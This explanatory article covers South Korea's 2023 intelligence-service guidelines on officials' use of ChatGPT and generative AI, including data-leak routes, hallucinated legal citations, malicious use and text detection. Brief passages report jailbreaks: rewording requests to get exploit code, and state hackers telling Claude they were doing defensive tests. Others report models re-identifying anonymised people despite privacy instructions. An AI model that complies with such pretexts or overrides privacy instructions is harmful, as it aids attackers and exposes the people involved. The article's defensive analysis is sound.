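# South Korea's 2023 intelligence-service guidelines on ChatGPT and generative AI in government

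## Who issued the guidelines, why, and with what authority

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) issued the "Security Guidelines for the Use of Generative AI such as ChatGPT" (below, the 2023 guideline) for the country's public bodies in June 2023. The guideline covers officials' use of commercial chatbots and the systems that agencies build themselves on the same kind of model. The NIS is a spy agency that also sets and checks the cybersecurity rules for ministries, local governments and public institutions.

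Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned in data. ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI launched in November 2022, answers questions in ordinary language by adding one likely piece of text after another. Likely text can still be wrong, and false output that reads as if it were accurate is called a hallucination. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so anything an official types into it leaves the agency and goes to a private foreign company.

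South Korean agencies also practise network separation, keeping the internal work network apart from the internet, often by giving each official two computers. An official who wants to use ChatGPT must therefore do so on the internet side, where work files are not supposed to be.

### The NIS as the government's security office

The NIS descends from the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, founded in 1961, and has had its present name since 1999. It answers to the president and is best known for espionage and counter-espionage, especially against North Korea. That work is relevant to how even a county office uses a chatbot, because people who track foreign hackers know how intrusions work, and some of the hackers who most worry Seoul work for North Korea. Britain has a similar arrangement, in which the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises government on the same questions, is part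 of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ.

The legal basis is the National Intelligence Service Act. Since a December 2020 revision, the agency's duties under the Act have included preventing and responding to cyberattacks on central government bodies, local governments and designated public institutions. The Electronic Government Act gives the NIS a more specific power. Agencies that store or send electronic documents over a network must use security measures that the NIS director has confirmed are safe, and the NIS may check that they have done so.

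Private companies fall outside this remit. The Ministry of Science and ICT is responsible for them, working through the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Samsung could therefore decide for itself whether its engineers could use ChatGPT, while a city government had to take the NIS into account. The Inter-American Development Bank study *National Cybersecurity Law Governance and Infrastructure in the Republic of Korea* covers the Korea Internet & Security Agency and two other specialist bodies, the National Security Research Institute and the Financial Security Institute.

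How much a public body had to heed the NIS depends partly on inspection. The NIS evaluates the cybersecurity of state and public bodies, and in September 2026 it announced a tougher evaluation at Cyber Summit Korea. *국정원, 국가·공공기관 사이버보안 평가 강화* (방, 2026, ZDNet Korea) reports that an agency's security staff must equal at least 10 per cent of its information-technology staff, and its security budget at least 15 per cent of its information-technology budget. In 2027 the evaluation will also cover more bodies, including the metropolitan and provincial education offices. These 2026 rules tell us little about how closely anyone inspected chatbot use in 2023, but they do explain why a security officer in a public body would hesitate to ignore an NIS document, whatever its formal status.

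The NIS had no unit dedicated to AI when it wrote the 2023 guideline. It founded one, the National AI Security Center, in February 2025. According to *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026), the center is meant to act early against threats such as leaks of sensitive information, and the NIS plans to extend its safety evaluations from language models to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence.

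South Korean civil-liberties groups have for years opposed bills that would widen the NIS's role in cybersecurity, because they fear surveillance and because a security office that is also a secret service is hard for outsiders to check. Their objection is stronger against powers to monitor networks than against advice that anyone can read.

### From the leak fears of spring 2023 to the June release

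The government was receptive to ChatGPT at first. On 13 February 2023, visitors tried it at an open discussion session in Government Complex Sejong, which houses many ministries. By April, large companies had grown wary. *Korean companies scramble to issue guidelines for ChatGPT over data leak fears* (Baek, 2023) described Samsung, SK, LG and POSCO hurrying to write internal rules for chatbots. The companies cited foreign firms that had blocked ChatGPT at work to protect confidential information, and they ran campaigns urging their own employees to be careful.

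Samsung Electronics then went further. On 2 May it told its workers that it was banning generative AI services from its internal system, Aju Daily reported, because the chatbot had provided answers based on Samsung's exclusive source code. Most accounts place the harm earlier, when engineers pasted code into the chatbot. Doing so disclosed the code, whether or not it later appeared in someone else's answer.

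One day later, Aju Daily reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT had sent a notice about ChatGPT to the agencies, institutes and other organisations under it. The ministry did not prohibit ChatGPT but urged caution, particularly with personal information and confidential work materials. Aju Daily connected this leniency with the government's wish to promote AI services. The notice went only to the ministry's own organisations, and its exact wording is uncertain because the report relies on anonymous sources. Still, it is the earliest sign of the government's eventual position that officials may use ChatGPT but must be careful what they enter into it. The NIS took much the same position two months later, which is better evidence that the government had settled on it, because the NIS, unlike the ministry, is not charged with promoting the AI industry.

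According to Jung, in *Korea's spy agency to release security guidelines on ChatGPT*, the NIS started drafting the guidelines with outside experts in April, aiming to take advantage of AI while limiting its complications. Samsung's ban of 2 May therefore cannot have prompted the project, but the wider worry about leaks that Baek described in April very likely did.

The NIS announced the guideline publicly on Sunday 11 June. It said it would release the text to government departments and agencies later that month and keep updating it, to protect the national interest against capabilities that AI offers to everyone, including people with ill intentions. Kwon Tae-kyoung, a scholar at Yonsei University in Seoul who took part in the project, said in a statement that "developing security regulations is as important as developing the technology itself", and that people should use AI based on security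 policies. Jung named two prominent worries about the technology, both of which became headings in the finished text: the leakage of personal or work-related information and the creation of realistic fake news.

In the spring of 2023, a ban was a realistic option for governments as well as companies, and some other governments had already chosen it. Jung listed Russia, China and Cuba as countries that had banned ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not offer the service there anyway, and Italy as the first Western country to do so, in March 2023. Italy imposed its ban over privacy and lifted it after OpenAI made changes that satisfied the authorities.

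*Korea aims to tackle security threats posed by generative AI* (Baek, 2023) reports that the science ministry also held a session in Seoul in June with academics, government agencies and security companies on threats from generative AI and their consequences for industry. The ministry was talking to industry while the NIS wrote guidelines for government.

The guideline's exact release date and method of distribution are unclear. A presentation from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, attributes the guideline to the NIS and dates it to June 2023, without giving a day. Jung's article, written before the release, identifies the intended recipients only as government departments and agencies. The NIS may have sent an official letter, posted the file on a website, left other bodies to pass it on, or done all of these. Copies reposted online do not show who received the original.

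### What the document contains

The 2023 guideline opens with an overview of the technology and developments abroad, followed by a list of threats. It then has a question-and-answer chapter for users and a chapter for agencies that want to build systems on generative AI, and it closes with a single page of seven rules. The chapter on building systems is easy to overlook because the title mentions ChatGPT. It is the part that connects the guideline to network separation and to the required security review, the NIS check that an agency must pass before starting certain information-technology projects.

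The seven threats are false information, misuse of AI models, fake services, data leakage, and weaknesses in plug-ins, extensions and programming interfaces. A plug-in is an add-on that lets the AI service use outside data or software, such as a travel site's booking system. An extension is outside software, usually in a web browser, that uses the AI service. A programming interface lets one program send requests to another, and an agency that builds its own chatbot on a commercial model will normally depend on one.

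The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released a comparable list of risks on 1 August 2023, which the ITU presentation reproduces. OWASP's ten risks include sensitive-information disclosure, insecure plug-in design and overreliance on output, all of which have close equivalents in the NIS list. They also include model theft and denial of service, in which an attacker overloads the model; the NIS has no heading for either. OWASP has no entry for fake services or for criminals who use a sound model to write phishing emails. The lists differ because OWASP wrote for people who build applications, while the NIS had to think first of clerks who search for ChatGPT in a browser.

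The closing page puts the advice to users in seven rules:

1. Do not enter sensitive information, such as non-public agency information or personal data.
2. Check the output again for accuracy, ethics and suitability.
3. Do not use the service for crime, such as spreading fake news, producing illegal material or hacking.
4. Before using output, check whether it infringes copyright or other intellectual property, or breaks another law.
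5. Do not use the service unethically, for instance by maliciously feeding it false information to learn from.
6. Check that plug-ins and extensions are secure before using them.
7. Strengthen the security settings of the login account and manage the account with care.

Rule 1 has the most effect of these rules. It bars officials from entering "sensitive information", the guideline's collective term for material that includes not only state secrets but also unpublished drafts and lists of names. Rule 2 is the only other rule that affects every use, since it makes officials responsible for checking text that a machine wrote. Rules 3 and 5 change less. Hacking and spreading illegal material are against the law with or without rule 3, and few civil servants are likely to try to corrupt a model's training, which rule 5 addresses.

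### Advice, with binding law on either side

The document's status is clearer in Korean than in English. The NIS used the loanword *gaideurain*, "guideline", in its title, while the agency's standing directive on information security for public bodies is a *jichim*, which English translators also often render as "guideline". Public bodies must follow the directive, and the requirement of security review comes from it. The 2023 guideline's chapter for users advises information-security officers, the staff responsible for each agency's systems, and states no penalty of its own. The ITU presentation lists the guideline under "Regulating the use of AI in South Korea", which is accurate only in a loose sense.

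A welfare officer who pastes an applicant's name, resident registration number and medical history into ChatGPT to get a summary breaks rule 1. The guideline sets no penalty for that, but the Personal Information Protection Act also applies, and it does carry penalties. If a ministry official pastes in an unannounced policy draft with no personal data in it, that Act does not apply, but civil servants have a statutory duty of confidentiality and their employer can discipline them for breaching it. An official can ask for an outline of a speech about a budget that the government has already published, provided that the official checks the result. If a city decides to build a chatbot for residents, it may face a binding requirement rather than advice, because the project may need to pass the NIS's review before it can start.

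The guideline creates few duties. It tells officers how existing duties apply to a new tool, which was useful in 2023 because no statute mentioned chatbots and an officer might reasonably have doubted whether typing information into one counted as disclosure. It does less to deter carelessness that breaks no other law. An official who puts a hallucinated figure into an internal memo has ignored rule 2, but will probably face no consequences unless some harm follows.

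The guideline is also not a ban, although rule 1 read alone could suggest one. Rules 2, 4, 6 and 7, which include instructions to verify output and secure logins, would be pointless if officials could not use the services. The chapter on building systems is written on the assumption that agencies will commission such tools themselves. Later events fit this reading. In August 2025 the NIS briefed about 800 information-security officials from state and public institutions on the safe use of AI, and MLex's *South Korea's spy agency convenes AI security officials from public institutions* (2025) reports that more than 60 per cent of the country's major state and public institutions had adopted AI by then. The guideline did not prevent this adoption, but how much it encouraged it is unknown.

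An agency head can still ban ChatGPT where the NIS guidelines permit it, and an official cannot cite the guidelines to override a stricter agency rule. In most offices, whether officials could use ChatGPT in practice depended on the information-security officer and how broadly that officer interpreted "non-public agency information".

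## What officials may not enter, and how data leaks

The 2023 guideline bars officials from entering "sensitive information". This includes any agency material that is not public, as well as people's identity numbers, financial details, login data such as passwords, and information about their health, religion or political views.

"Sensitive information" has a narrower meaning in South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act than in the guideline. In the Act, it means data on matters such as beliefs, political opinions and health, and a separate article covers identity numbers. An unpublished road plan that names nobody is therefore sensitive information under the guideline but not under the Act.

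Officials can usually recognise a resident registration number or a diagnosis, but deciding what counts as non-public is harder. A press release due out tomorrow is not yet public, and a meeting agenda may be unpublished even though nobody would object to its release. The Official Information Disclosure Act helps a little because it lists grounds on which agencies may withhold records, such as an ongoing internal review. But those grounds are meant for answering citizens' requests, and each agency applies them itself.

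The NIS left this boundary to the agencies, which still drew it differently three years later. *국정원, N2SF 데이터 분류 가이드라인 연내 마련…공공 AI·클라우드 활성화 기대* (박, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the NIS was drafting a data classification guideline, with the scheme of the US standards institute NIST as a reference, because agencies had used different criteria to grade data as classified, sensitive or open. Two offices acting in good faith could have reached opposite decisions about whether the same agenda could be entered.

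### How entered text can leak

An official first discloses data by pressing enter in a chatbot. 곽 (2026) explains in *생성형 AI도 보안 관리 대상으로…대응 영역 넓히는 보안업계* that older security tools mostly checked the attachments and recipients of emails and messages, but text pasted from a document into a chatbot's input box goes outside without an attachment.

Depending on the provider, the conversation may then become training data for later models. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Cyber Security Guidance on Generative AI for Public Sector Bodies* (2023), told departments that this would almost certainly happen, and that they could reasonably expect the information to surface one day when someone else queried the model.

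For that to happen word for word, the model must have memorised the text. Training makes a model give a higher probability to the passages it has seen. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it retains some passages exactly, and a person who supplies the opening words may get the rest. In 2021 a team led by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including one person's name, email address and telephone number. Models memorise mainly text that recurs often in their training data, so a memo that one official pastes once is unlikely to come back verbatim. The Irish warning was too confident on this point, although an agency cannot check what a provider trained on.

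Membership inference is a subtler attack, in which somebody works out whether a particular record was in the training data without extracting the record itself. The attacker measures the model's loss on the record, which is a score for how badly the model predicts it. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the loss is

L = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it).

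A loss of 0.5 means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 61 per cent, and a loss of 3 means about 5 per cent. If a sentence about a named debtor has a loss of 0.5, while the same sentence with other names has a loss of around 3, the model was probably trained on the sentence with the real name. If the training data came from a debt-counselling office, that alone reveals something private. The attack requires access to the model's probabilities, and it works better on a small model trained many times on a few thousand records than on a large one trained only once on most of its text.

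The remaining routes don't depend on training, because the provider also stores conversations. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. If a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply could stay in a shared connection and go to the next person who used it. The fault also exposed some subscribers' payment details. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, found that 687 people in the country were affected and fined OpenAI 3.6 million won that July for reporting the leak late. Of all the routes, this one had the most recent evidence when the NIS was drafting its guidelines.

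The provider's staff can also read stored conversations, for instance to investigate abuse, and a court can order the provider to hand them over. Hackers may break into the database. The NCSC pointed out that queries and answers remain linked to a user's account, so a thief would learn who asked what, and could use an AI model to sort the stolen data into profiles of people to deceive or blackmail. An intelligence service worried about North Korean hackers would see a foreign company's archive of questions from named South Korean officials as an obvious target for them, even if no single question held a secret.

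### What each precaution closes

The NIS's precautions for users cover these routes unevenly:

| Precaution | What it closes or narrows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry ban | Every route, for text that the official keeps out | Text that the official wrongly thinks harmless |
| Switching off training | Reuse for training, and so memorisation and membership inference | Transmission, storage, staff access, display bugs, hacking |
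| Switching off chat history | Old conversations that a display bug or a stolen account would expose | Transmission, and any copy the provider keeps for its own purposes |
| Separate work account | Mixing of work and private conversations; work history that stays with an official who changes jobs | Everything on the provider's side |
| Pseudonymisation | Identification by someone who merely glances at the text | Inference from context, and secrets that are not about people |

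Officials are most likely to overrate the setting that stops OpenAI from training on their conversations. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in April 2023, at first as a single control for both chat history and training. Even when a user turned both off, OpenAI kept each new conversation for 30 days to check for abuse. A court can also require OpenAI to keep conversations longer than the stated period. In May 2025 the US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and this duty lasted until September. If an official had deleted a conversation from an ordinary consumer account that June, it would have disappeared from view, but OpenAI would still have kept it.

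Regulators now treat limiting the use of data for training and turning off chat history as separate settings. A public poster produced jointly by the French and South Korean data-protection authorities, CNIL's *Generative AI & privacy* (2026), has one line on training and another on temporary mode and chat history. With either setting, the text still leaves the user's computer. Opting out of training is still worth doing because it is free and closes the one route that is hard to undo, but it does not justify entering anything the entry rule forbids.

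### A budget memo on two networks

Suppose an official in a ministry's planning office wants to cut a six-page memo on next year's budget, which the minister has not yet approved, to half a page for a briefing. The memo is on an internal-network computer that cannot open ChatGPT because network separation keeps it off the internet. The memo therefore cannot leak this way, even if the official doesn't know the rules. The official writes the summary by hand or uses a model inside the agency, if there is one.

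An official can open ChatGPT on the internet computer, where the memo is not stored, but can still retype its main figures in ten minutes. Only the rule on what may be entered then protects the memo, unless the agency has installed software that inspects text before it leaves. 곽 describes two such South Korean products. Jiransoft's checks what an employee has typed just before it is sent and blocks or masks sensitive parts, while Fasoo AI's also analyses the context to catch business secrets that follow no fixed format. A filter can easily recognise a 13-digit resident registration number, but recognising that a budget total is still unpublished is much harder, because the same number will be harmless once the government announces it.

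Removing every name from the memo does little to protect it, because the sensitive information is the funding. A sentence about halving the funds for a new icebreaker identifies one ministry and one programme even without names. The memo is still non-public agency information, so the rule still forbids entering it. The official can instead ask ChatGPT for a half-page budget briefing template, without entering any content from the memo, and fill it in on the internal network.

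### Why removing names often fails

Pseudonymisation makes more sense for a file about a person, where identity is the main thing to protect, but ordinary details can identify someone as surely as a name. The NIS concedes in the 2023 guideline that a model may infer from context who a text is about. In a July 2026 opinion column, 정 (2026), in *[기고] 공공부문 AI 보안, N2SF 2.0 제정 필요성…AI시대 새로운 안전장치* imagines an official who deletes the resident registration numbers and the agency's name from a report and pastes in the rest, thinking it safe, although the AI can use clues in the remaining text to reconstruct what was deleted.

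Experiments from the same year support the column's scenario. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed names, handles and links. Given these summaries, an AI agent that could search the web correctly named 226 of the 338 users. Of the names it offered, 90 per cent were right, and the cost was one to four dollars a person. The agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also have used, but the lower price matters for a stolen archive, because a thief could never have afforded an investigator for each of a million conversations.

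Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested the defence more directly. They had a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, removed direct identifiers, and asked various AI models to name the speaker. The five strongest set-ups named 47 to 48 per cent correctly. With web search turned off, three models named 15 to 28 per cent from what they had retained in training. When Wen and Li masked the usual kinds of names in a sample of interviews that the models had solved, at least one model still identified the right person in 85.3 per cent of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, though several models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

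These figures overstate the danger to an ordinary citizen. The Hacker News users had published their own identities, and the people behind the artificial interviews had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their web pages. When Wen and Li tried to identify the people in 1,250 real anonymised interviews released by the AI company Anthropic, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. A pensioner who has never posted online is much harder to find by searching the web.

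Government files may still identify people after masking, however. Both research teams cite Latanya Sweeney's estimate from 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth single out about 87 per cent of Americans. A South Korean resident registration number begins with the date of birth, followed by a digit that shows the holder's sex, and offices commonly mask only the digits after that. If the text also names a neighbourhood, even a careful official may leave in roughly the same three details. Someone who already has another list, such as one of hospital patients, could then identify the person without searching the web.

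An agency also cannot rely on the model to withhold names. When Wen and Li added privacy instructions, the share of correct identifications fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already retrieved it while searching.

### When the agency trains the model

An agency that trains a model itself takes on the provider's task of keeping training data from leaking. A city might, for example, adapt a model to ten years of residents' complaints so that it can draft replies. The privacy commission issued a guide for such projects in August 2025. According to *개인정보보호위원회, ‘생성형 인공지능(AI) 개발활용을 위한 개인정보 처리 안내서’ 배포* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm Shin & Kim, the commission warns that a model may output its source data unchanged or be used to infer sensitive facts. It recommends deleting, pseudonymising or anonymising sensitive data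 before training, and filtering the finished system's inputs and outputs.

Automatic filtering is the easiest step. A program can find resident registration, telephone and bank account numbers by their format, and a language model can look for names and illnesses. Filtering will still miss phrases that identify someone indirectly, such as "the only dentist on the island".

Removing duplicates reduces memorisation. One complaint may appear in the archive twelve times because five departments forwarded it to each other, and each copy makes the model more likely to memorise the wording. Every forwarded version has a different header, so the city has to look for near-copies as well as exact ones. Even after duplicates are removed, the model can still memorise parts of a complaint that appears only once.

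Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on that trace. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of models that training might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. To achieve this, the trainer caps how far any one record can move the model at each step and adds random noise. With ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. An attacker who began with even odds that a resident's complaint was in the data could then become at most about 88 per cent sure, and would usually be much less sure. Google trained VaultGemma, a small language model released in September 2025, with ε = 2 and judged it about as useful as ordinary models from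 five years earlier.

The loss of accuracy would probably be greater for the city, because the same noise distorts results more when there are fewer records to average it out. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each letter is a record, a resident who wrote thirty letters has much weaker protection than the stated level.

Machine unlearning aims to remove a resident's letter from a model when the resident asks for deletion after training. Deleting the letter from the archive does not change the model. The sure method is to retrain without the letter. This is expensive, but a city that trained separate parts of its system on separate slices of the archive only has to retrain one part. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model until it stops producing the text, but they may only suppress it, so that a differently worded question or a little more training brings it back.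 For a city with a modest archive, cleaning the data before training is a better use of money than planning to unlearn it later.

### The entry rule in Ireland and Japan

Ireland and Japan set different limits. The Irish NCSC issued stricter guidance on 1 June 2023, days before the NIS announced its own. It recommended blocking generative AI by default, with exceptions for an approved business need, and told staff not to use public versions for work. Staff with access were not to enter government information or anything else they would not normally want made public. Japan's ministries first reached an agreement in May 2023. The March 2025 version, デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *ChatGPT等の生成AIの業務利用に関する申合せ（第2.1版）* (2025), sets different rules for different types of contract. Officials may not enter confidential information into a service that anyone can join by accepting standard terms, because a ministry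 usually cannot demand special security from such a provider, and they need approval even for harmless material. Under an individually negotiated contract, a ministry may allow some information from the middle of Japan's three confidentiality grades if it assesses the risks, logs prompts and answers, and obtains the consent of an inter-ministry committee. The NIS's entry rule for users is looser than both countries' rules on who may use a chatbot, and less flexible than Japan's on what a ministry may enter under a negotiated contract.

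The argument for a plain ban on entering sensitive information is that officials can follow it. They can ask whether they would mind seeing the information in a newspaper, without knowing about retention periods, contract terms or re-identification research, all of which may change within months. Pseudonymising data is much harder, because the official must guess what a stranger with a search engine could deduce and cannot test the guess.

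A ban also rules out much of the work officials most want help with, and some will do that work on a private phone instead, where the agency can't see it. The Japanese デジタル社会推進会議幹事会 warns that such unapproved use raises the risk of a leak. A Jiransoft employee told 곽 in December 2026 that customers had stopped asking whether to use AI or block it, and now asked how to manage its use and prove that they had done so. Jiransoft sells tools for this, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, and its customers include companies that can set their own rules. The plain ban still seems the better rule for most officials using consumer chatbots, with an exception for pseudonymised text if someone trained in pseudonymisation approves it. The ban works only if the agency also tells its staff what it considers public, with examples from their own files.

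## False output, malicious use and unsafe add-ons

Besides the entry rule, which governs what officials put into a chatbot, the 2023 guideline covers the chatbot's output and the software around it. A chatbot may give an official the wrong refund rule by mistake. A criminal may use the same chatbot to write a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. A browser extension may steal an official's login even when the model works correctly. These problems need separate remedies because checking every fact in an answer doesn't stop an extension from stealing a password.

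### Why fluent answers can be wrong

The NIS attributed false output to bias in the training data, a lack of recent data, and hallucination. A model trained on far more text about American than Korean employment law may apply American assumptions to a question about dismissal. The free version of ChatGPT in June 2023 was trained on text up to September 2021, so it had no information about laws passed in 2022. Hallucination can occur even when the training data are balanced and current.

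Legal citations are a common case of false output because they have a fixed form. A model that has read thousands of references to "Article 12, paragraph 3" can produce another, whether or not the paragraph exists. The lawyer 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, points out that an invented ruling has a realistic case number and the usual layout, so readers cannot filter it out by eye and need a procedure for checking.

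The guideline lists three harms: social disorder, high-risk decisions and misled decisions. A false disaster warning that spreads online could cause disorder, and a wrong answer about who qualifies for a benefit could cost a family its income. The last two overlap, since most bad high-risk decisions are also misled. The NIS recommended comparing several sources, consulting official documents, checking the date of the information and considering whether the answer is plausible.

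### A regulation in a reply to a citizen

Suppose a resident cancels a swimming course at a city sports centre and asks for a full refund. An official asks a chatbot to draft a reply, without giving it the resident's name. The draft refuses the request and cites Article 9, paragraph 2 of the city's sports facilities ordinance, which supposedly requires seven days' notice.

The plausibility check does not help here, because many sports centres have such a rule. Comparing several sources may not help either if the official looks at two websites that copied the same mistake, or asks the chatbot again. 정 recalls that a lawyer in a 2023 New York case asked ChatGPT whether the rulings it had supplied were real, and accepted its answer that they were. Six of them did not exist, and the court fined him 5,000 dollars.

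The official should instead open the ordinance in the government's online legal database and read the article. Article 9, paragraph 2 may not exist, or it may deal with opening hours, so confirming the number is not enough. Lee (2026), in *AI 'ghost cases' haunt South Korean courtrooms*, describes a lawyer in Gwangju who cited a real article of the Civil Procedure Act for something it did not contain. If the article does require seven days' notice, the official still has to check when the city introduced the rule, because a rule introduced in March may not apply to a cancellation in February.

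Of the four checks, reading the official document catches the most, and it takes a few minutes. 정 also considers it essential to record who compared the text with which source and what they changed, which the four checks do not include. 정 would check everything in documents that go outside the organisation, but only samples of internal reference material. By that standard, the refund letter needs a full check, however small the sum.

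Public bodies have already made this mistake. Israeli police cited two legal clauses that did not exist when they asked a court to let them keep a man's phone, according to Ynetnews' *Judge slams police for using fake ChatGPT legal citations in court case*. The man's lawyer noticed, and the police withdrew the response. In South Korea, 81 per cent of judges surveyed by the Supreme Court in October 2026 had come across rulings invented by AI, according to 김 (2026), *판사 81% “AI가 만든 ‘가짜 판례’ 경험”*. This is the share of judges who had seen at least one, so it does not show how common such citations are. Courts have opposing lawyers who look for errors, but a resident who receives a letter from the city will probably believe it.

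Residents also bring chatbot answers to officials. 이데일리's *"챗GPT는 아니라던데?" 따지고…'AI 비서' 시켜 무한 전화 민원* (2026) describes an official at a Seoul community centre who turned down a subsidy application because documents were missing. The applicant cited a chatbot to dispute the decision. Officials can respond to such challenges much better by showing the rule itself than by citing another chatbot answer.

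The checks will matter to more officials as ministries adopt AI for legal work. In August 2026, 박 (2026) reported in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입* that the government planned to give 47 central ministries On-AI by that December. The system helps officials review statutes and draft reports.

### What the NIS feared from malicious users

The NIS expected criminals to use generative AI to phish, imitate a particular person's writing style, write malicious code and create fake news. Imitation makes phishing more dangerous because a clerk who would ignore a clumsy message from a stranger may open an attachment from someone who writes like the head of the department.

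Korean security experts voiced similar fears at the science ministry's forum on 13 June 2023. asiae.co.kr's *ChatGPT Security Threats Require Simultaneous Regulation and Cooperation* quotes Lee Sang-geun, a professor of information security at Korea University, as saying that a model would at first refuse to write code for attacking a weakness in a program, but would write and explain it if the user rephrased the request. Kim Jung-hee of the Korea Internet & Security Agency said that generative AI had made hacking skills easier to acquire. Kim also said that phishing emails made up more than 74 per cent of cyber threats in the country's public sector, and that the damage would grow if ChatGPT could write them better than people. The figure covers all phishing emails, not just those written by AI, but it explains why email worried the government most.

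The companies at the forum spoke more about protecting their own data. The telecoms company KT was discussing a dedicated ChatGPT space with Microsoft, and a manager at LG CNS said firms allowed ChatGPT only in closed environments or filtered what employees sent. Yoon Doo-sik, the head of Jiransoft Security, predicted a major incident unless the ministry, the police, telecoms companies and academics worked together.

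Later incidents support Lee's point about rewording a request. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations after telling it they were doing defensive security tests. Two months earlier, the South Korean security firm Genians described a phishing attack in which the North Korean group Kimsuky used ChatGPT to help fake a military identity card.

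An NIS guideline would not have stopped any of these attackers, and a foreign hacker has no reason to read one. The best argument for the guideline is that it prepares the targets. A clerk who knows that a perfectly written email can be fake will not trust it for its style alone. But this helps only if the clerk also has a reliable way to check whether the email is genuine, and the guideline's advice on that was weak.

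### Can an official recognise machine-written text?

The NIS told readers to look for abrupt changes of topic and contradictions, and to use AI-text detectors such as GPTZero and DetectGPT. Those signs were useful for spotting text from earlier models, which often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Later models seldom do so in a short email.

Most people can no longer tell AI-generated content from human work. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts, some of them written by models from six families, and found that readers could not distinguish the machine-written texts from the human ones. Readers' attention also declined as they went on. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of various kinds of AI-made content. Seventeen cast doubt on whether people did better than chance, and the rest reported accuracy between 54 and 78 per cent. Training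 raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent in earlier work summarised in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

People who use these models every day do much better at spotting machine-written text. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five experienced users, deciding by majority vote, misjudged only one of 300 articles, and paraphrasing did not fool them. The result is hard to apply to a busy office, where one person decides alone. Remarks quoted in the paper also count against the NIS's clues, because they describe perfect grammar as a sign of a machine and small digressions as a sign of a human writer. An official who distrusts every sudden change of topic may therefore suspect the wrong letters.

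DetectGPT, which Stanford researchers published in early 2023, uses a cleverer idea. It makes many slightly reworded versions of a text and compares how probable a language model finds them:

d = log p(original) − average of log p(reworded versions)

A model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability, so almost any rewording lowers that probability and d is large. Rewording a person's text may raise or lower the probability, so d tends to be smaller. If a letter has a log probability of −200 and its reworded versions average −230, d is 30, which suggests that a machine wrote it. With −300 and −304, d is only 4. The method works best with the probabilities of the model that wrote the text. An official who receives a suspicious email does not know which model that was, and for a commercial chatbot would usually have to substitute another model.

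AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) tested six on human text and text from the Chinese model DeepSeek. GPTZero scored 100 per cent on the AI text and 98.2 per cent on the human text, while AI Text Classifier scored 3.24 per cent on the AI text. With only 49 samples of each kind, one mistake shifts a result by about two points, so GPTZero's score is promising but not a reliable estimate of how it would perform in everyday use. According to *Beyond Detection*, evasion techniques can also make AI text nearly undetectable to software.

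Even a detector with GPTZero's score would cause problems for a city that screened its mail for AI writing. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 letters come from AI and that the detector wrongly flags 1.8 per cent of the others. It would flag all 50, plus about 17 letters written by people, so a quarter of its warnings would be false. Even the correct warnings would not prove wrongdoing, because a resident may have used ChatGPT only to make a complaint more polite. False alarms may also affect some groups more than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) examines this risk for autistic writers and describes the accuracy that vendors advertise, up to 99.6 per cent, as largely unverified.

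Officials do better to ask whether a message is true than whether AI wrote it. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers correctly identified the source of truthful AI text only 44.6 per cent of the time, but correctly judged whether it was true 65.8 per cent of the time. For false AI text, the figures were 58.6 and 75.1 per cent. These readers saw news-style texts and output from older models, but judging truth should also be easier than judging authorship in email, where an official can also confirm the request by another route. If the department head seems to be asking for a list of staff, a call to the head's usual number will show whether the request is real, no matter who or what wrote the email.

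### Fake services, extensions and stolen keys

In June 2023, a government official could easily end up using a fake ChatGPT service. OpenAI had released an iPhone app in May but didn't release one for Android until July, so every Android app offered as ChatGPT in June came from someone else. The NIS warned about such fake services and told users to go to the official source.

Browser extensions can be unsafe even when they come from an official store. In March 2023 Google removed a fake ChatGPT extension from its Chrome store after the security firm Guardio found that it was hijacking Facebook accounts. More than 9,000 people had installed it. The extension appeared to work normally because it delivered ChatGPT answers beside search results.

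The rule on permissions gives some protection because Chrome shows, before installation, what an extension may do, such as read and change data on every website. An extension that only summarizes articles does not need that access to an official's webmail. Updates fix known weaknesses but can introduce new ones. In December 2024, attackers tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven and used the stolen access to send out a malicious update to the company's extension. Users who followed the update rule received it automatically. Installing fewer extensions therefore protects an office better than keeping many up to date.

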